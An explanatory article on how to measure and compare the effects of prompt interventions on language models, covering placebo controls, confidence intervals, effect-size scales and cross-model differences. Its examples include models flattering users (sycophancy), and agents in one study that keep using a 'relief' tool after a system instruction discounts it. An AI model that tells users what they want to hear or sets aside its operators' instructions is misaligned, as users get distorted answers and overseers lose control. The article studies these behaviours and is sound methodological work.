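# Effect sizes, ceiling effects and sample sizes in testing prompt interventions across language models

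## What a prompt trial measures

A large language model is a program that produces text in response to other text, called its prompt. Developers can change the model's behaviour by changing only the prompt, which leaves the model's weights (the numerical parameters that training produced) as they were. A prompt intervention is text added to the prompt for this purpose, such as an instruction to admit uncertainty or to put accuracy before agreement with the user. It usually goes into the system prompt, which *The System Prompt Illusion* (Usama and Chang, 2026) describes as a block of instructions that comes before the user's input and specifies the model's persona, safety constraints, output format or area of expertise.

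A prompt trial tests whether an added text works. The experimenter gives a model a set of scenarios (questions or test situations), once with the text and once with a control prompt, and compares the responses. Everything else has to stay the same. In *How Prompts Move Language Model Behavior*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025) varied only the prompt. They kept the same model, task input, output format and decoding procedure (the method for picking each next word from the model's probabilities), so a systematic difference in the answers had to come from the prompt.

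The behavioural score is the share of responses that show the wanted behaviour, or the average rating of that behaviour on a graded scale. The baseline is the score under the control prompt. The gain is the score with the intervention minus the baseline, in percentage points unless another scale is named. Some studies score the unwanted behaviour instead, so a successful intervention produces a negative gain. For instance, *SyPS* (2026) measures sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. It subtracts a model's sycophancy score under a neutral prompt from its score under an instruction to judge independently.

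Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026), in *FIGS*, tested eight current models in conversations where a simulated user pressed for agreement or praise. Under the baseline system prompt, Gemini 3.8 Flash failed on sycophancy in 64.4% of 390 scenarios. A prompt that told it to prioritise accuracy cut this to 7.4%. The same prompt cut GPT-6 Astra's failure rate from 27.4% to 3.1%. The drop was 57.0 percentage points for Gemini and 24.3 for GPT-6 Astra, but this doesn't necessarily mean the prompt worked better on Gemini, because GPT-6 Astra's rate could fall by at most 27.4 points.

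### Choosing the control prompt

The simplest control is to leave the added text out. A developer can use that comparison to see whether adopting the instruction would change the model's behaviour, but not why. Any added text makes the input longer and may displace a default system message, and these changes can shift a model's answers whatever the text is about. A neutral text of similar length has the same side effects, so subtracting its score, rather than the score with no text, comes much closer to isolating the effect of the instruction's content.

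The side effects of adding text to a prompt can be large. *The Quine Test* (Babu, Yamshchikov and Shpilman, 2026) gave ten models 110 choices between two short options and measured how far each model's probability of picking an option moved when a new text went into its system prompt. Another model's description of itself moved the probabilities by 0.119 on average. Unrelated prose of the same length moved them by 0.094, about four fifths as far. Repeating the questions with an unchanged prompt moved them by 0.044 through random variation alone.

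These figures count movement in any direction, and much of it may cancel out when a score averages over many scenarios, but some might not. Babu and colleagues note that their results are consistent with a disturbance that pulls extreme probabilities towards the middle, although they did not establish the mechanism. If that is what happens, irrelevant text would raise the score of a model with a low baseline and lower that of a model with a high baseline. In a trial without a neutral text, the two models would then appear to respond differently to the instruction.

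An empty system prompt is also not a neutral baseline. In *The Quine Test*, where the reference condition was a generic assistant prompt, removing the prompt changed the answers nearly as much as replacing it with 529 words about ocean currents. Similarity to the reference answers was 0.960 with no prompt and 0.954 with the ocean text, compared with 0.979 when the reference condition was repeated.

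In some trials the neutral text accounts for the whole gain. In *Right Tool, Right Job*, Wasserman and Beauchemin (2026) trained a model with 125 million parameters on French and tried to help it with three English tasks by placing pairs of French and English words before each question. Relevant pairs raised its average accuracy by 2.33 points over no added text. Random pairs raised it by 2.60 points, and pairs that matched an English word with itself, which hold no information about translation, raised it by 1.60. An earlier version of the experiment had shown gains of 5 to 9 points, partly because the answer template had also changed from English to French between the two conditions. The model is tiny by current standards, so the size of the effect may not carry over to large models, but the mistake of changing the template between conditions could happen with a model of any size.

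In *Form, Not Content?*, İşcan (2026) turns the point into a two-step rule. A text must first beat no intervention, then beat a placebo of the same form with the relevant content removed. If it passes only the first step, its effect comes from its form. İşcan applied the rule to small code-writing models retrying tasks they had failed. Of 40 hard tasks, the models passed the screening tests on 10 when the retry prompt contained real information about their errors, and on 12 when it contained the placebo.

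In other experiments, neutral text has almost no effect. *Do Images Speak Louder than Words?* (2026), a test of misinformation on models that read images and text, found that accuracy stayed close to 100% over four rounds of conversation with neutral paragraphs of matched length, while a single persuasive paragraph caused a much larger drop. The effect of neutral text can therefore range from almost nothing to as much as that of the real instruction, and only testing it shows which case applies. This test matters most when gains are small. A placebo effect of two or three points would make little difference to a 57-point change, but it could account for most of a five-point one.

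A good neutral text resembles the intervention in everything except the content under test. *Explain-then-Process* (2025), which tests whether explaining a grammatical rule helps models judge sentences, uses an explanation of an unrelated rule as its control. *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) compares a reminder about false correlations with a placeholder reminder, of about the same length, to consider both groups and give a clear, properly formatted answer. This is a strict control, since a request to consider both groups may itself improve the answer a little. A single neutral text can also have quirks, so Babu and colleagues used two styles. They found that prose about everyday scenes disturbed the answers somewhat more than the passage on ocean currents. *Few-Shot Degradation Is Not What It Seems* (2026), a study of 12 models, recommends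 random text or another length-matched text as a standard control, which requires only one more run of the model per example.

### Turning responses into scores

A trial next has to turn each reply into a number. A simple rule is enough when the answer has a fixed form. Babu and colleagues' program records the first standalone A or B in a reply, so it wrongly counts "I cannot select A or B" as an A. However, only 163 of the 96,504 readable replies in the main experiment contained both letters, and stricter rules barely changed the results.

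The added text can change how often a model answers at all. Some of the lowest shares of readable replies in *The Quine Test* came from a model whose system prompt told it to say it had no preferences. An analyst who drops unreadable replies compares different sets of scenarios under the two prompts. Counting them as failures avoids this, but then the score mixes refusals with the behaviour being measured.

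Measuring honesty or sycophancy in free conversation requires reading the transcripts, and researchers often use a second language model, an LLM judge, to do this. In *FIGS* the judge reads the whole transcript and scores it from 1, a pass, to 4, a failure that is central to the reply or persists across turns. Pulipaka and colleagues then count any score of 2 or more as a failure and the rest as passes. They checked the judge against human labels with a chance-corrected measure of agreement that equals 1 when two raters always agree. On the sycophancy labels, the judge reached 0.75 in one set of transcripts, where pairs of humans reached 0.60, and 0.63 in a second set held back for testing. A judge at that level still makes mistakes, which can distort the measured gain from a prompt.

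A binary score is easy to interpret but discards information. A response that improves from 4 to 2 is still a failure, so the improvement doesn't change the pass rate. In *FIGS*, about a third of the sycophancy failures under the baseline prompt were severe, with a score of 3 or 4, whereas 93% of those that remained under the accuracy prompt were mild. The prompt had improved responses that still counted as failures. A score also measures only the behaviour it was designed for. Under the same accuracy prompt, Gemini 3.8 Flash failed to respond properly to what users shared about their feelings and circumstances in 41.8% of the 110 scenarios that tested for this, up from 5.5%.

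### An invented pilot and its three questions

In this invented example, a researcher writes an instruction to make models more honest and tests it on two models, X and Y, in a pilot (a small first study). Each model responds to the same 20 scenarios twice, once with the instruction and once with a neutral text of similar length. A judge marks each response as good or not good.

| Model | Good responses, control prompt | Good responses, instruction | Gain |
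|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10 of 20 (50%) | 14 of 20 (70%) | 20 points |
| Y | 18 of 20 (90%) | 19 of 20 (95%) | 5 points |

To conclude that the instruction works on X, does next to nothing for Y, and so works better on X is to make three separate claims. The first concerns X's gain of 20 points, the second Y's gain of 5 points, and the third the 15-point difference between those gains. All three numbers come from the same 80 responses, but each has its own uncertainty.

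### Standard errors, intervals and tests

The uncertainty arises because the 20 scenarios stand in for a much larger number that the researcher could have written. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends treating any test of a language model as an experiment whose questions come at random from an unseen larger population. Another 20 scenarios would have given somewhat different scores. The standard error describes how much a score would typically vary from one such sample to the next. For a share p of good responses in n independent scenarios it is

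√(p(1 − p)/n).

X's baseline is 0.5 with 20 scenarios, so its standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5/20) = 0.112, or about 11 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, here from about 28% to 72%. If researchers repeated the study many times and computed an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value. The formula assumes a large number of scenarios, so it is only a rough guide with 20. For Y's 19 out of 20, it gives an interval that ends above 100%.

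A gain has a larger standard error than either of the scores behind it, because both scores vary. The simplest estimate is the square root of the sum of the two squared standard errors. X's score has a standard error of about 11 points without the instruction and 10 with it, so the standard error of its gain is √(11.2² + 10.2²), or about 15 points. The 95% interval for the gain then runs from roughly −10 to +50 points, so the pilot is compatible with either a very useful instruction or a mildly harmful one. Both sets of responses come from the same scenarios, but this calculation treats them as unrelated. Miller recommends working from the difference on each question, which usually gives a smaller standard error. That requires knowing which scenarios changed, and the totals in the table do not show this.

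A significance test checks whether a result would be surprising if there were no true effect. The significance level, usually 5%, is the rate of false alarms the researcher accepts when there is no true effect. A gain is significant at the 5% level when its 95% interval excludes zero, which X's does not. Power is the probability that a study detects an effect of a stated size if the effect exists. When power is low, a non-significant result is only weak evidence that there is no effect, so İşcan warns that the failure of real error information to beat the placebo is no evidence that the two are equivalent.

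Testing the gains on X and Y separately does not show whether the prompt works better on X. Suppose the percentages in the table had come from 60 scenarios per model instead of 20. By the same formulas, the interval for X's gain would run from about 3 to 37 points, and the interval for Y's from about −4 to 14. Only X's interval excludes zero, so the instruction would have a significant effect on X but not on Y. The difference between the gains would still be 15 points, with a standard error of about 10 because it combines the uncertainty of both gains, and its interval would run from about −5 to 35. The data would be consistent with the instruction helping both models equally, or even helping Y slightly more. Both gains can also be significant while one is clearly larger. Distinguishing these cases requires a test of the difference itself, which statisticians call a test of the interaction.

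*Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) compares the accuracy of two models when given no explanation, a real explanation or a placebo explanation. With real explanations, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 36.7% to 43.3%, while DeepSeek-R1's fell from 53.3% to 52.5%. These results are only weak evidence that explanations help one model and not the other, because the test of the interaction gave a p-value of 0.332. If explanations had the same effect on both models, about a third of such studies would still show a difference at least this large.

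## How to express the size of an effect

The pilot's instruction raised the share of good responses by 20 percentage points on X and 5 on Y. On other scales, the two effects look almost equal, or the effect on Y looks larger. In the formulas below, p₀ is the share of good responses under the control prompt and p₁ is the share with the intervention.

### Four scales for a share of good responses

The percentage-point gain is

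p₁ − p₀.

A developer deciding whether to adopt an instruction usually needs this number, because it shows how many more good responses to expect. If the pilot's results held in general, the instruction would add 20 good responses per 100 on X, but only 5 on Y.

The share of failures removed divides the gain by the failure rate under the control prompt:

(p₁ − p₀)/(1 − p₀).

X went from 10 failures to 6, so the instruction removed 40% of them. Y went from 2 to 1, a 50% reduction, so on this scale the effect was larger for Y. This scale is useful for a model that rarely fails but does serious harm when it does, because halving the harmful responses may matter a lot even if the share of good responses rises by only five points. However, the percentage can depend on very few responses. With one more failure under the instruction, Y's reduction would have been zero.

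Large differences in percentage-point gains can disappear when the effect is expressed as the share of failures removed. In the sycophancy test in *FIGS*, the accuracy prompt lowered the failure rate by 57.0 percentage points for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 24.3 for GPT-6 Astra, but it removed almost the same share of each model's failures (88.5% and 88.7%).

A relative change also depends on which outcome the researcher counts. The number of good responses rose by 40% on X (from 10 to 14) but by only 5.6% on Y (from 18 to 19). A writer who reports that an instruction "improved honesty by 40%" is therefore being ambiguous unless they state what the 40% is a share of.

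The odds ratio avoids this problem. The odds of a good response are the share of good responses divided by the share of failures, and the odds ratio compares the odds under the two prompts:

[p₁/(1 − p₁)] / [p₀/(1 − p₀)].

X's odds rose from 1 (10 to 10) to 2.33 (14 to 6), so its odds ratio is 2.33. Y's odds rose from 9 (18 to 2) to 19 (19 to 1), a ratio of 2.11. Counting failures instead of good responses would turn these ratios into their reciprocals, 0.43 and 0.47, and leave the comparison between the models unchanged.

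An odds ratio of 2.33 would take a model from 10% to about 21%, from 50% to 70%, or from 90% to 95.5%. The same odds ratio is possible at any baseline between 0% and 100%, which is why statistical models of yes-or-no outcomes usually use its logarithm, the change in log-odds. A researcher who compares language models on this scale assumes that an equally effective prompt shifts each model's log-odds by the same amount. Prompts may not work that way, so it matters whether a difference between models also appears on other scales.

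Readers often mistake an odds ratio for a ratio of probabilities. X's odds ratio was 2.33, but X was 1.4 times as likely to respond well with the instruction as without it (70% against 50%). The odds ratio also fails to give a usable effect size when a model has no failures. If Y had scored 20 out of 20 with the instruction, its odds ratio would have been infinite.

Cohen's h is a scale that the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed for comparing two shares:

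h = 2 arcsin √p₁ − 2 arcsin √p₀,

with the angles in radians. It is 0.41 for X and 0.19 for Y. The formula stretches the two ends of the percentage scale, where scores vary less from sample to sample. After this stretching, each score has a standard error of about 1/√n for n independent scenarios, whatever its value. A given h therefore takes roughly the same number of scenarios to detect at any baseline. An h of 0.2 corresponds to a rise from 50% to 60%, from 90% to 95.2%, or from 99% to almost exactly 100%.

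This makes h convenient for planning a study. In *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured*, Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues (2026) used it to set the size of an audit comparing ChatGPT's chat interface with direct access to the same model through OpenAI's API. They calculated that detecting an h of 0.2 with 80% power at the 5% significance level would take at least 197 questions per benchmark. That number matches the formula for comparing one share with a fixed value. The formula for comparing two independent sets of responses gives 393 per set. Neither formula fits the audit exactly, because it put the same questions to both interfaces. Encarnación and colleagues treat 197 as a minimum that does not guarantee enough power for every comparison.

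| Scale | X | Y | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage-point gain | 20 | 5 | Estimating how many more good responses the instruction would produce |
| Share of failures removed | 40% | 50% | Estimating how much of the existing problem the instruction would solve |
| Odds ratio | 2.33 | 2.11 | Comparing or modelling changes from different baselines |
| Cohen's h | 0.41 | 0.19 | Planning sample sizes for shares |

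If X and Y had started from the same baseline, all four scales would have ranked them in the same order. The scales disagree here because there is no single natural way to compare a move from 50% to 70% with a move from 90% to 95%. A researcher who chooses the scale after seeing the results can therefore make either model look more responsive.

### Cohen's d and its denominator

Many trials use graded ratings rather than a pass or fail. Their results often appear as Cohen's d, the difference between two means divided by a standard deviation:

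d = (M₁ − M₀)/s.

Here M₁ is the mean score with the intervention, M₀ is the mean score with the control prompt, and s is a standard deviation, which measures the spread of scores around their mean. Dividing by s removes the units, so a researcher can compare an effect on a 4-point rating with one on a 100-point rating. If each good response in the pilot counts as 1 and each failure as 0, d is 0.42 for X and 0.19 for Y, almost the same as h.

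s can stand for several different standard deviations. The usual choice is the pooled standard deviation of individual scores under the two prompts, which is √((s₀² + s₁²)/2) when both prompts have the same number of responses. Some researchers use only s₀, the standard deviation under the control prompt, because the intervention cannot have affected it. When both prompts face the same scenarios, a researcher can also divide the mean change per scenario by the standard deviation of those changes. Another option is to average the responses within each run, conversation or game and use the standard deviation of those averages. The resulting effect sizes are all called d or a close variant, and they can differ several-fold on the same data.

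A gain on a percentage scale cannot exceed 100 points, but d has no upper limit. A 35-point gain gives a d of 7 if the standard deviation is 5 points, and a d of 35 if it is 1 point. Language models can easily produce such small standard deviations, since a model may answer the same input in nearly the same way every time. If its responses never vary under either prompt, the standard deviation is zero and d has no finite value.

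Averaging has a similar effect. Suppose a prompt raises a model's cooperation rate from 32.5% to 67.5% in a game where each move is either cooperative or not. The standard deviation of single moves is about 47 percentage points, so d is 0.75. If the researcher instead treats the average of each 20-move game as one observation, and the moves are independent, the standard deviation falls to about 10.5 points and d rises to 3.3. With 100-move games, d would be about 7.5. The prompt has the same effect on each move in all three calculations.

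An effect size is meant to describe the effect itself, so it should not grow just because the games are longer, whereas a standard error should shrink as more data are collected.

### Why "small", "medium" and "large" do not carry over

Cohen suggested calling a d of 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large, as rough conventions for research on human behaviour. The standard deviation in that research usually reflects how much people differ from one another. If scores follow a bell curve, a treatment with a d of 0.8 moves the average person from the middle of the untreated group to above about 79% of it. Psychologists can compare that shift with the effects of other treatments measured in people over decades.

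In a trial on one model, the standard deviation reflects differences between scenarios, random variation between repeated responses, or both, rather than differences between people. The experimenter has a lot of control over each source. Twenty similar scenarios will usually produce a narrower spread than twenty varied ones. Lowering the temperature, which controls how random the model's word choice is, usually makes repeated responses more alike. Either decision can move an effect from "medium" to "large" without changing the gain.

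The labels also don't reflect how much an effect matters in practice. The convention for h is the same as for d, so a rise from 90% to 95.2% counts as small, even though it would prevent more than half of the model's failures. That could matter a great deal if the failures were instructions for self-harm. But a large d can describe a trivial change in wording that a model makes very consistently.

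### Contemplative prompting as a test case

*Contemplative Artificial Intelligence* (Laukkonen, Inglis and colleagues, 2025) tests prompts drawn from Buddhist thought. It proposes four principles for aligning AI: mindfulness, emptiness (holding beliefs and goals lightly), non-duality (not drawing a rigid line between self and others) and boundless care. The abstract of the August 2025 version reports an ordinary d of 0.96 on AILuminate, a benchmark of potentially harmful requests, and an extraordinary "d=7+" on a prisoner's dilemma task.

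The appendix to a version of the paper that leaves out the game describes the AILuminate test in detail. Laukkonen and colleagues gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, 100 requests from the benchmark under seven conditions. The standard condition used only the request. Four conditions each added text about one principle. In a sixth, called prior relaxation, the model wrote down its possible biases and then answered with those reflections in view. The last combined all four principles. GPT-4o also scored the safety of each response from 0 to 100.

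| Prompt | Mean score | Standard deviation | Gain | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 59.42 | 17.04 | – | – |
| Emptiness | 64.65 | 14.46 | 5.23 | 0.33 |
| Prior relaxation | 68.86 | 15.27 | 9.44 | 0.58 |
| Mindfulness | 69.38 | 14.83 | 9.96 | 0.62 |
| Non-duality | 71.26 | 15.67 | 11.84 | 0.72 |
| Boundless care | 71.63 | 14.64 | 12.21 | 0.77 |
| All four principles | 74.71 | 14.86 | 15.29 | 0.96 |

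The appendix gives d only for the combined prompt. The other values in the table are the difference in means divided by the pooled standard deviation. The same formula gives 0.956 for the combined prompt, close to the published 0.9615, so the denominator of the published d must be the standard deviation of individual response scores. Dividing by the standard deviation of the standard condition alone would give 0.90.

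Every condition used the same 100 requests, so a researcher could also divide the mean change by the standard deviation of the changes. That requires the correlation between scores on the same requests under the two prompts, which the appendix does not give. With a correlation of 0.5, d would be 0.95, and with a correlation of 0.8 it would be about 1.5. The published significance test treats the seven sets of scores as if they came from unrelated groups. On that test, every prompt except emptiness did significantly better than the standard condition, and an analysis of the change on each request might well have detected a difference for emptiness too.

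It is less clear what the 15-point gain consists of. The judge gave 20% of the weight to harmfulness and 15% each to clear refusals and avoiding bias. The other half went to depth of wisdom, empathetic tone, acknowledging uncertainty and constructive guidance. The combined prompt asks the model to be honest about uncertainty and show compassion, so the judge rewarded some of the qualities the prompt asked for. In one published example, a student asks for help cheating on a test. Under the standard prompt, GPT-4o refused in one short sentence, while under boundless care it declined with sympathy and suggested ways to study. The longer reply may be more helpful, but both were safe. The standard condition also had no neutral text of similar length, so some of the gain could come from any request to pause and think. A d of 0.96 could therefore reflect a large improvement in safety, a large change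 in tone, or a mixture.

The figure for the prisoner's dilemma is much harder to interpret. In this game, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The abstract reports that the contemplative prompts raised cooperation and joint reward, but it does not give the rates, the number of games or the standard deviation.

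If s is the pooled standard deviation of single moves, a d above 7 for cooperation requires the cooperation rate to rise by at least 96 percentage points, for example from 0% to just over 96%. If the actual rise was smaller, s must be the standard deviation of something less variable than single moves, such as the average of a whole game. In that case, d mostly reflects how consistently the model played and how many moves went into each average. It does not show that the prompt worked seven times as well in the game as on the harmful requests.

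An informal rerun by the developer Shimo, *Prompt-Based Alignment Has a Ceiling*, illustrates the difference. Shimo gave three models a system prompt with the four principles and had each play 20 rounds against six fixed strategies. The cooperation rate of Qwen 2.5, a small model (7 billion parameters), rose from 52.5% to 99.2%. Shimo reported a d of 1.11, using an approximation based on single moves, while the pooled formula gives 1.30. From that baseline, even perfect cooperation would have given a d of only about 1.35. Qwen 3.5 went from 61.7% to 70.0%, with a d of 0.18, and GPT-4o-mini from 75.0% to 87.5%, with a d of 0.32. These models played each condition only once, so the differences between them are weak evidence, but this does not affect how d is calculated from the rates.

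The results for Qwen 2.5 also show how much d depends on the choice of denominator. Under the control prompt, its cooperation rate was 100% against three opponents and 5% against the other three. Under the contemplative prompt, it was 100% against five opponents and 95% against the sixth, a mean gain of 46.7 percentage points. If a researcher treats the six rates as the observations, dividing this gain by their standard deviation under the control prompt gives a d of 0.90, while dividing it by their standard deviation under the contemplative prompt gives a d of about 23.

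None of these values shows whether the change was desirable. Against an opponent that defected in every round, Qwen 2.5 with the contemplative prompt cooperated in 19 of 20 rounds and lost by 96 points to 1. Its total across the six opponents fell from 285 points to 271. Whether the change counts as a success depends on whether the experimenter wants more cooperation or a model that protects its user's interests.

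### What to report

The most useful result to publish is the raw count of good responses under each prompt, with the total number of responses. A reader can calculate the effect on any of the four scales for shares from "10 of 20 and 14 of 20", but can't recover the rates from an odds ratio or a d alone. When a study tests both prompts on the same scenarios, the report should also give how many scenarios improved and how many got worse. For graded ratings, the equivalent is the mean and standard deviation under each prompt, with the number of scenarios and repeats.

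One absolute and one relative scale are enough for most purposes. The gain in percentage points shows the practical consequence, and either the odds ratio or the share of failures removed shows how large that gain is relative to the baseline. Researchers should choose the relative scale before they see the results.

Each number needs an interval. For an odds ratio, the calculation starts with the logarithm, whose standard error is approximately

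√(1/a + 1/b + 1/c + 1/d),

where a and b are the numbers of good responses and failures with the intervention, and c and d are the same two counts under the control prompt (this d is a count, not Cohen's d). For X this is √(1/14 + 1/6 + 1/10 + 1/10), or 0.66. Going 1.96 standard errors either side of the logarithm of 2.33 and converting back gives an interval from 0.64 to 8.5. For Y the interval runs from 0.18 to 25. These intervals are only rough, but they make it obvious that the pilot cannot separate 2.33 from 2.11.

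Encarnación and colleagues follow much of this practice in their audit. They state how they chose the number of questions, report accuracy in each condition with 95% intervals, and give odds ratios with intervals for yes-or-no outcomes. They use d only for continuous measures, such as the similarity of two texts.

Anyone who reports d should name the standard deviation in the denominator and state whether it describes responses, scenarios or games. For the combined contemplative prompt, a full report would give the rise in mean score from 59.4 to 74.7 on 100 requests, a gain of 15.3 points with a 95% interval from about 10.9 to 19.7. Using the pooled standard deviation of individual responses, d is 0.96, with an interval from about 0.67 to 1.25. Both intervals are calculated as if the two sets of responses were unrelated.

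## How differently models respond to the same prompt

The same text rarely changes different models' scores by the same amount. Part of the difference can come from the choice of scale, as it did for Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-6 Astra in *FIGS*. Other differences are large on any scale, and a few texts seem to have helped one model and harmed another.

Unlike *FIGS*, most of the comparisons below used models that developers have since replaced. They show how differently models can respond to the same prompt and how such comparisons go wrong, but the results can't be used to rank the models people use now.

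### Ratings of strain after a tool that does nothing

*LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (Szeider, 2026) tested whether models describe their own state differently when only the surrounding wording changes. The experiment used four models from 2025: GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4. Each worked as an agent, repeatedly calling software tools and reading their replies. Its task was to submit data to a tool that rejected every submission with a new error. With each call, the model had to rate its strain from 1 (at ease) to 7 (maximum distress).

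A second tool had no effect on the task. According to its description, the model should use it when it noticed "elevated processing strain", and the tool would return the model to a neutral state. In the control runs, a plain status check took its place. Each model completed ten runs with each version, at about 50 calls per run. Szeider compared the rating at each use of the second tool with the rating at the next call.

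| Model | Uses of the relief tool | Rating at use | Change after relief tool | Change after neutral tool | d (single uses) | d (run averages) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 64 | 2.08 | −0.38 | −0.08 | 0.39 | 0.85 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 31 | 4.00 | −1.48 | 0.00 | 2.96 | 3.34 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29 | 4.66 | −1.52 | −0.30 | 1.22 | 1.94 |
| Grok 4 | 159 | 4.52 | −1.38 | −0.57 | 0.60 | 3.41 |

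The d for single uses is more than seven times as large for Opus 4.5 as for GPT-5.1, which greatly exaggerates how differently the models behaved. Opus, Gemini and Grok all changed by about one and a half points on the rating scale, but Opus has five times Grok's d because Opus's changes varied much less from one use to the next. Averaging the ratings within each run first gives Grok the largest d of the four.

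Only GPT-5.1 stands out on the rating scale, which Szeider attributes to its low starting rating. Subtracting the change after the neutral tool gives a fairer comparison. In Szeider's statistical model, the relief wording then lowers the rating by 0.27 points on GPT-5.1, 1.42 on Opus, 1.24 on Gemini and 0.77 on Grok. Opus's drop exceeds GPT-5.1's by 1.15 points, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.6 to 1.7, estimated from the published intervals. The corresponding intervals for Gemini (−0.2 to 2.1) and Grok (−0.3 to 1.3) include zero, so only Opus clearly reacted more strongly than GPT-5.1.

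Even this comparison has a weakness, because the models controlled when they used the tool. Grok used it for 32.2% of its calls and Gemini for 5.8%, so the ratings come from different moments in the task. The neutral tool partly corrects for this, but Opus used it only 10 times and Gemini 11 times.

The text in this experiment was a tool description rather than a system prompt. In a follow-up, Szeider added a system prompt instruction telling the models to rate only their progress on the task and to treat words such as "strain" and "baseline" as cosmetic. Gemini and Grok kept using the relief tool, and their ratings still fell afterwards, by 2.41 and 1.12 points respectively. (Gemini's figure is uncertain because one run supplied 17 of its 45 uses. The simple average over all uses was 1.71.) GPT-5.1 cut its use of the tool from 13.0% of calls to 3.2%. Opus stopped using it entirely, with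 no uses in ten runs, so a table of rating changes would have no figure for Opus and would miss the instruction's effect on it.

### One system prompt on two models from 2026

*When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (Won, Jang and Kim, 2026) found that Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5, both much closer to current models, responded about equally to the same system prompt. The models faced 18 dilemmas, such as workplace trade-offs, and chose between two options by answering with a single letter. Each model answered each dilemma 40 times without a system prompt and 40 times with one typical of AI agents, with the option labels swapped in half of the trials. The share of responses choosing a given option shifted by an average of 17.0 percentage points per dilemma for Opus and 12.6 for Sonnet, regardless of direction.

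These numbers average the size of the shift in either direction. They are not gains, and there is no baseline score, because neither option was the wanted one. Random variation alone produces a positive number. If a model splits evenly on a dilemma, two sets of 40 responses to the same prompt will differ by about 9 points on average. The difference will be smaller if the model has a firm preference. Won and colleagues call the two shifts comparable, and a gap of 4.4 points over 18 dilemmas is little reason to rank one model above the other.

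The same experiment gives a very different result when the outcome is refusals. Without the system prompt, Opus refused to choose in 85 of 720 trials (11.8%), and with it, in none. Sonnet never refused in either condition, so the prompt had no refusals to remove. The two models can therefore look alike or quite different, depending on which outcome the researcher measures.

Won and colleagues also found that the client, the software between the researcher and the model, can matter as much as the prompt. Moving Opus 4.8 from Anthropic's command-line client to direct access shifted its choices by 30.9 points on average, and Sonnet 5's by 16.8. The equivalent move for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 shifted its choices by only 0.8 points, but running it through a third client shifted them by about 25. Clients can add their own system prompts and limit how much a model reasons. A researcher who tests each company's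 model through that company's own client could therefore mistake a difference between clients for a difference between models.

### Effects that change direction

*Alignment as Iatrogenesis* (Fukui, 2026) makes the most dramatic claim of a reversal, which it calls "alignment backfire". In each simulation, one model played ten characters in a residential facility who faced increasing sexual and social coercion over 15 turns. Some or all of the characters had an extra instruction in their system prompt to refuse harmful demands, protect vulnerable people and keep reasoning ethically under pressure. The first experiment ran 150 simulations, half in English and half in Japanese, on Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from 2024.

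Fukui scored each simulation by counting keywords and text markers, and combined three shares of the characters' utterances into an index:

z(private thoughts) + z(sexual content) − z(protective language).

Here z is the number of standard deviations by which a simulation's share lies above or below the average. A higher index is supposed to mean a less healthy group. In English, the average index fell from 1.27 when no character had the instruction to −1.22 when all ten did. In Japanese it rose from −0.52 to 1.00. In an extension to 16 languages, the instruction lowered the index in eight and raised it or left it about the same in the other eight.

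The Japanese result is fragile. Hedges' g, which is Cohen's d with a correction for small samples, was 0.77, with a 95% interval from 0.06 to 1.92. Fukui describes this first experiment as exploratory and the reversal as unanticipated. Fukui also reports standardising the scores within each combination of condition and language, but that would make every average zero, so the published averages must come from some other procedure.

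The reversal also depends heavily on what the index counts as unhealthy. In Japanese, the instruction increased protective language by 63%, which lowers the index. The index rose anyway, so there must have been more private thoughts, more sexual content, or both. When all ten characters had the instruction, 69% of their private thoughts came in the single turn that introduced sexual themes, and reacting privately to such a scene is not obviously worse behavior. Refusals moved in the wanted direction in both languages. At the turn where the characters were under pressure to stay silent, the refusal rate rose from 52% to 74% in Japanese and from 62% to 75% in English. Fukui argues that the Japanese refusals were less useful because they appealed to the group ("let us all protect each other") instead of challenging a particular person or act. That may be right, but the index does not measure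 how useful a refusal is.

A later experiment tested the same instruction on GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B, with ten simulations for each combination of model, language and condition. Negative values in the table mean that the index fell, which was the intended effect.

| Model | g in English (95% interval) | g in Japanese (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | −1.84 (−3.24 to −1.06) | 0.77 (0.06 to 1.92) |
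| GPT-4o-mini | −1.21 (−2.38 to −0.45) | −0.50 (−1.27 to 0.37) |
| Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B | −0.62 (−1.64 to 0.21) | −0.14 (−1.10 to 0.68) |

Fukui concludes that the effect is specific to Llama, the only model to show a reversal in Japanese, but the evidence for a difference between the models is weaker than this implies. Llama's Japanese result exceeds GPT-4o-mini's by 1.27 (interval about 0.1 to 2.4) and Qwen's by 0.92 (interval about −0.2 to 2.1), using the usual approximation for the standard error of g. Besides changing the model, the later experiment used a lower temperature and a different standardisation.

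A smaller reversal appears in the data of *Prompting Science Report 1* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025), from the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School. The report tested GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini on the 198 PhD-level, multiple-choice science questions in the GPQA Diamond benchmark. Each model answered each question 100 times under each of four prompts. Two of the prompts differed only in whether they began with "Please answer the following question" or "I order you to answer the following question".

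GPT-4o's accuracy was 61 points higher with "Please" than with the order on one question and 63 points lower on another, but most of these differences cancelled out over the whole benchmark. If a question counts as passed when the model answers it correctly in most attempts, GPT-4o's pass rate was 4.0 points higher with the order and GPT-4o-mini's was 6.6 points higher with "Please". The two effects differ by 10.6 points, with a rough interval from 4 to 17. This would be good evidence of a reversal if it were the only comparison, but Meincke and colleagues compared six pairs of prompts at three pass marks, and at the two stricter marks the models differ by 3 points or less.

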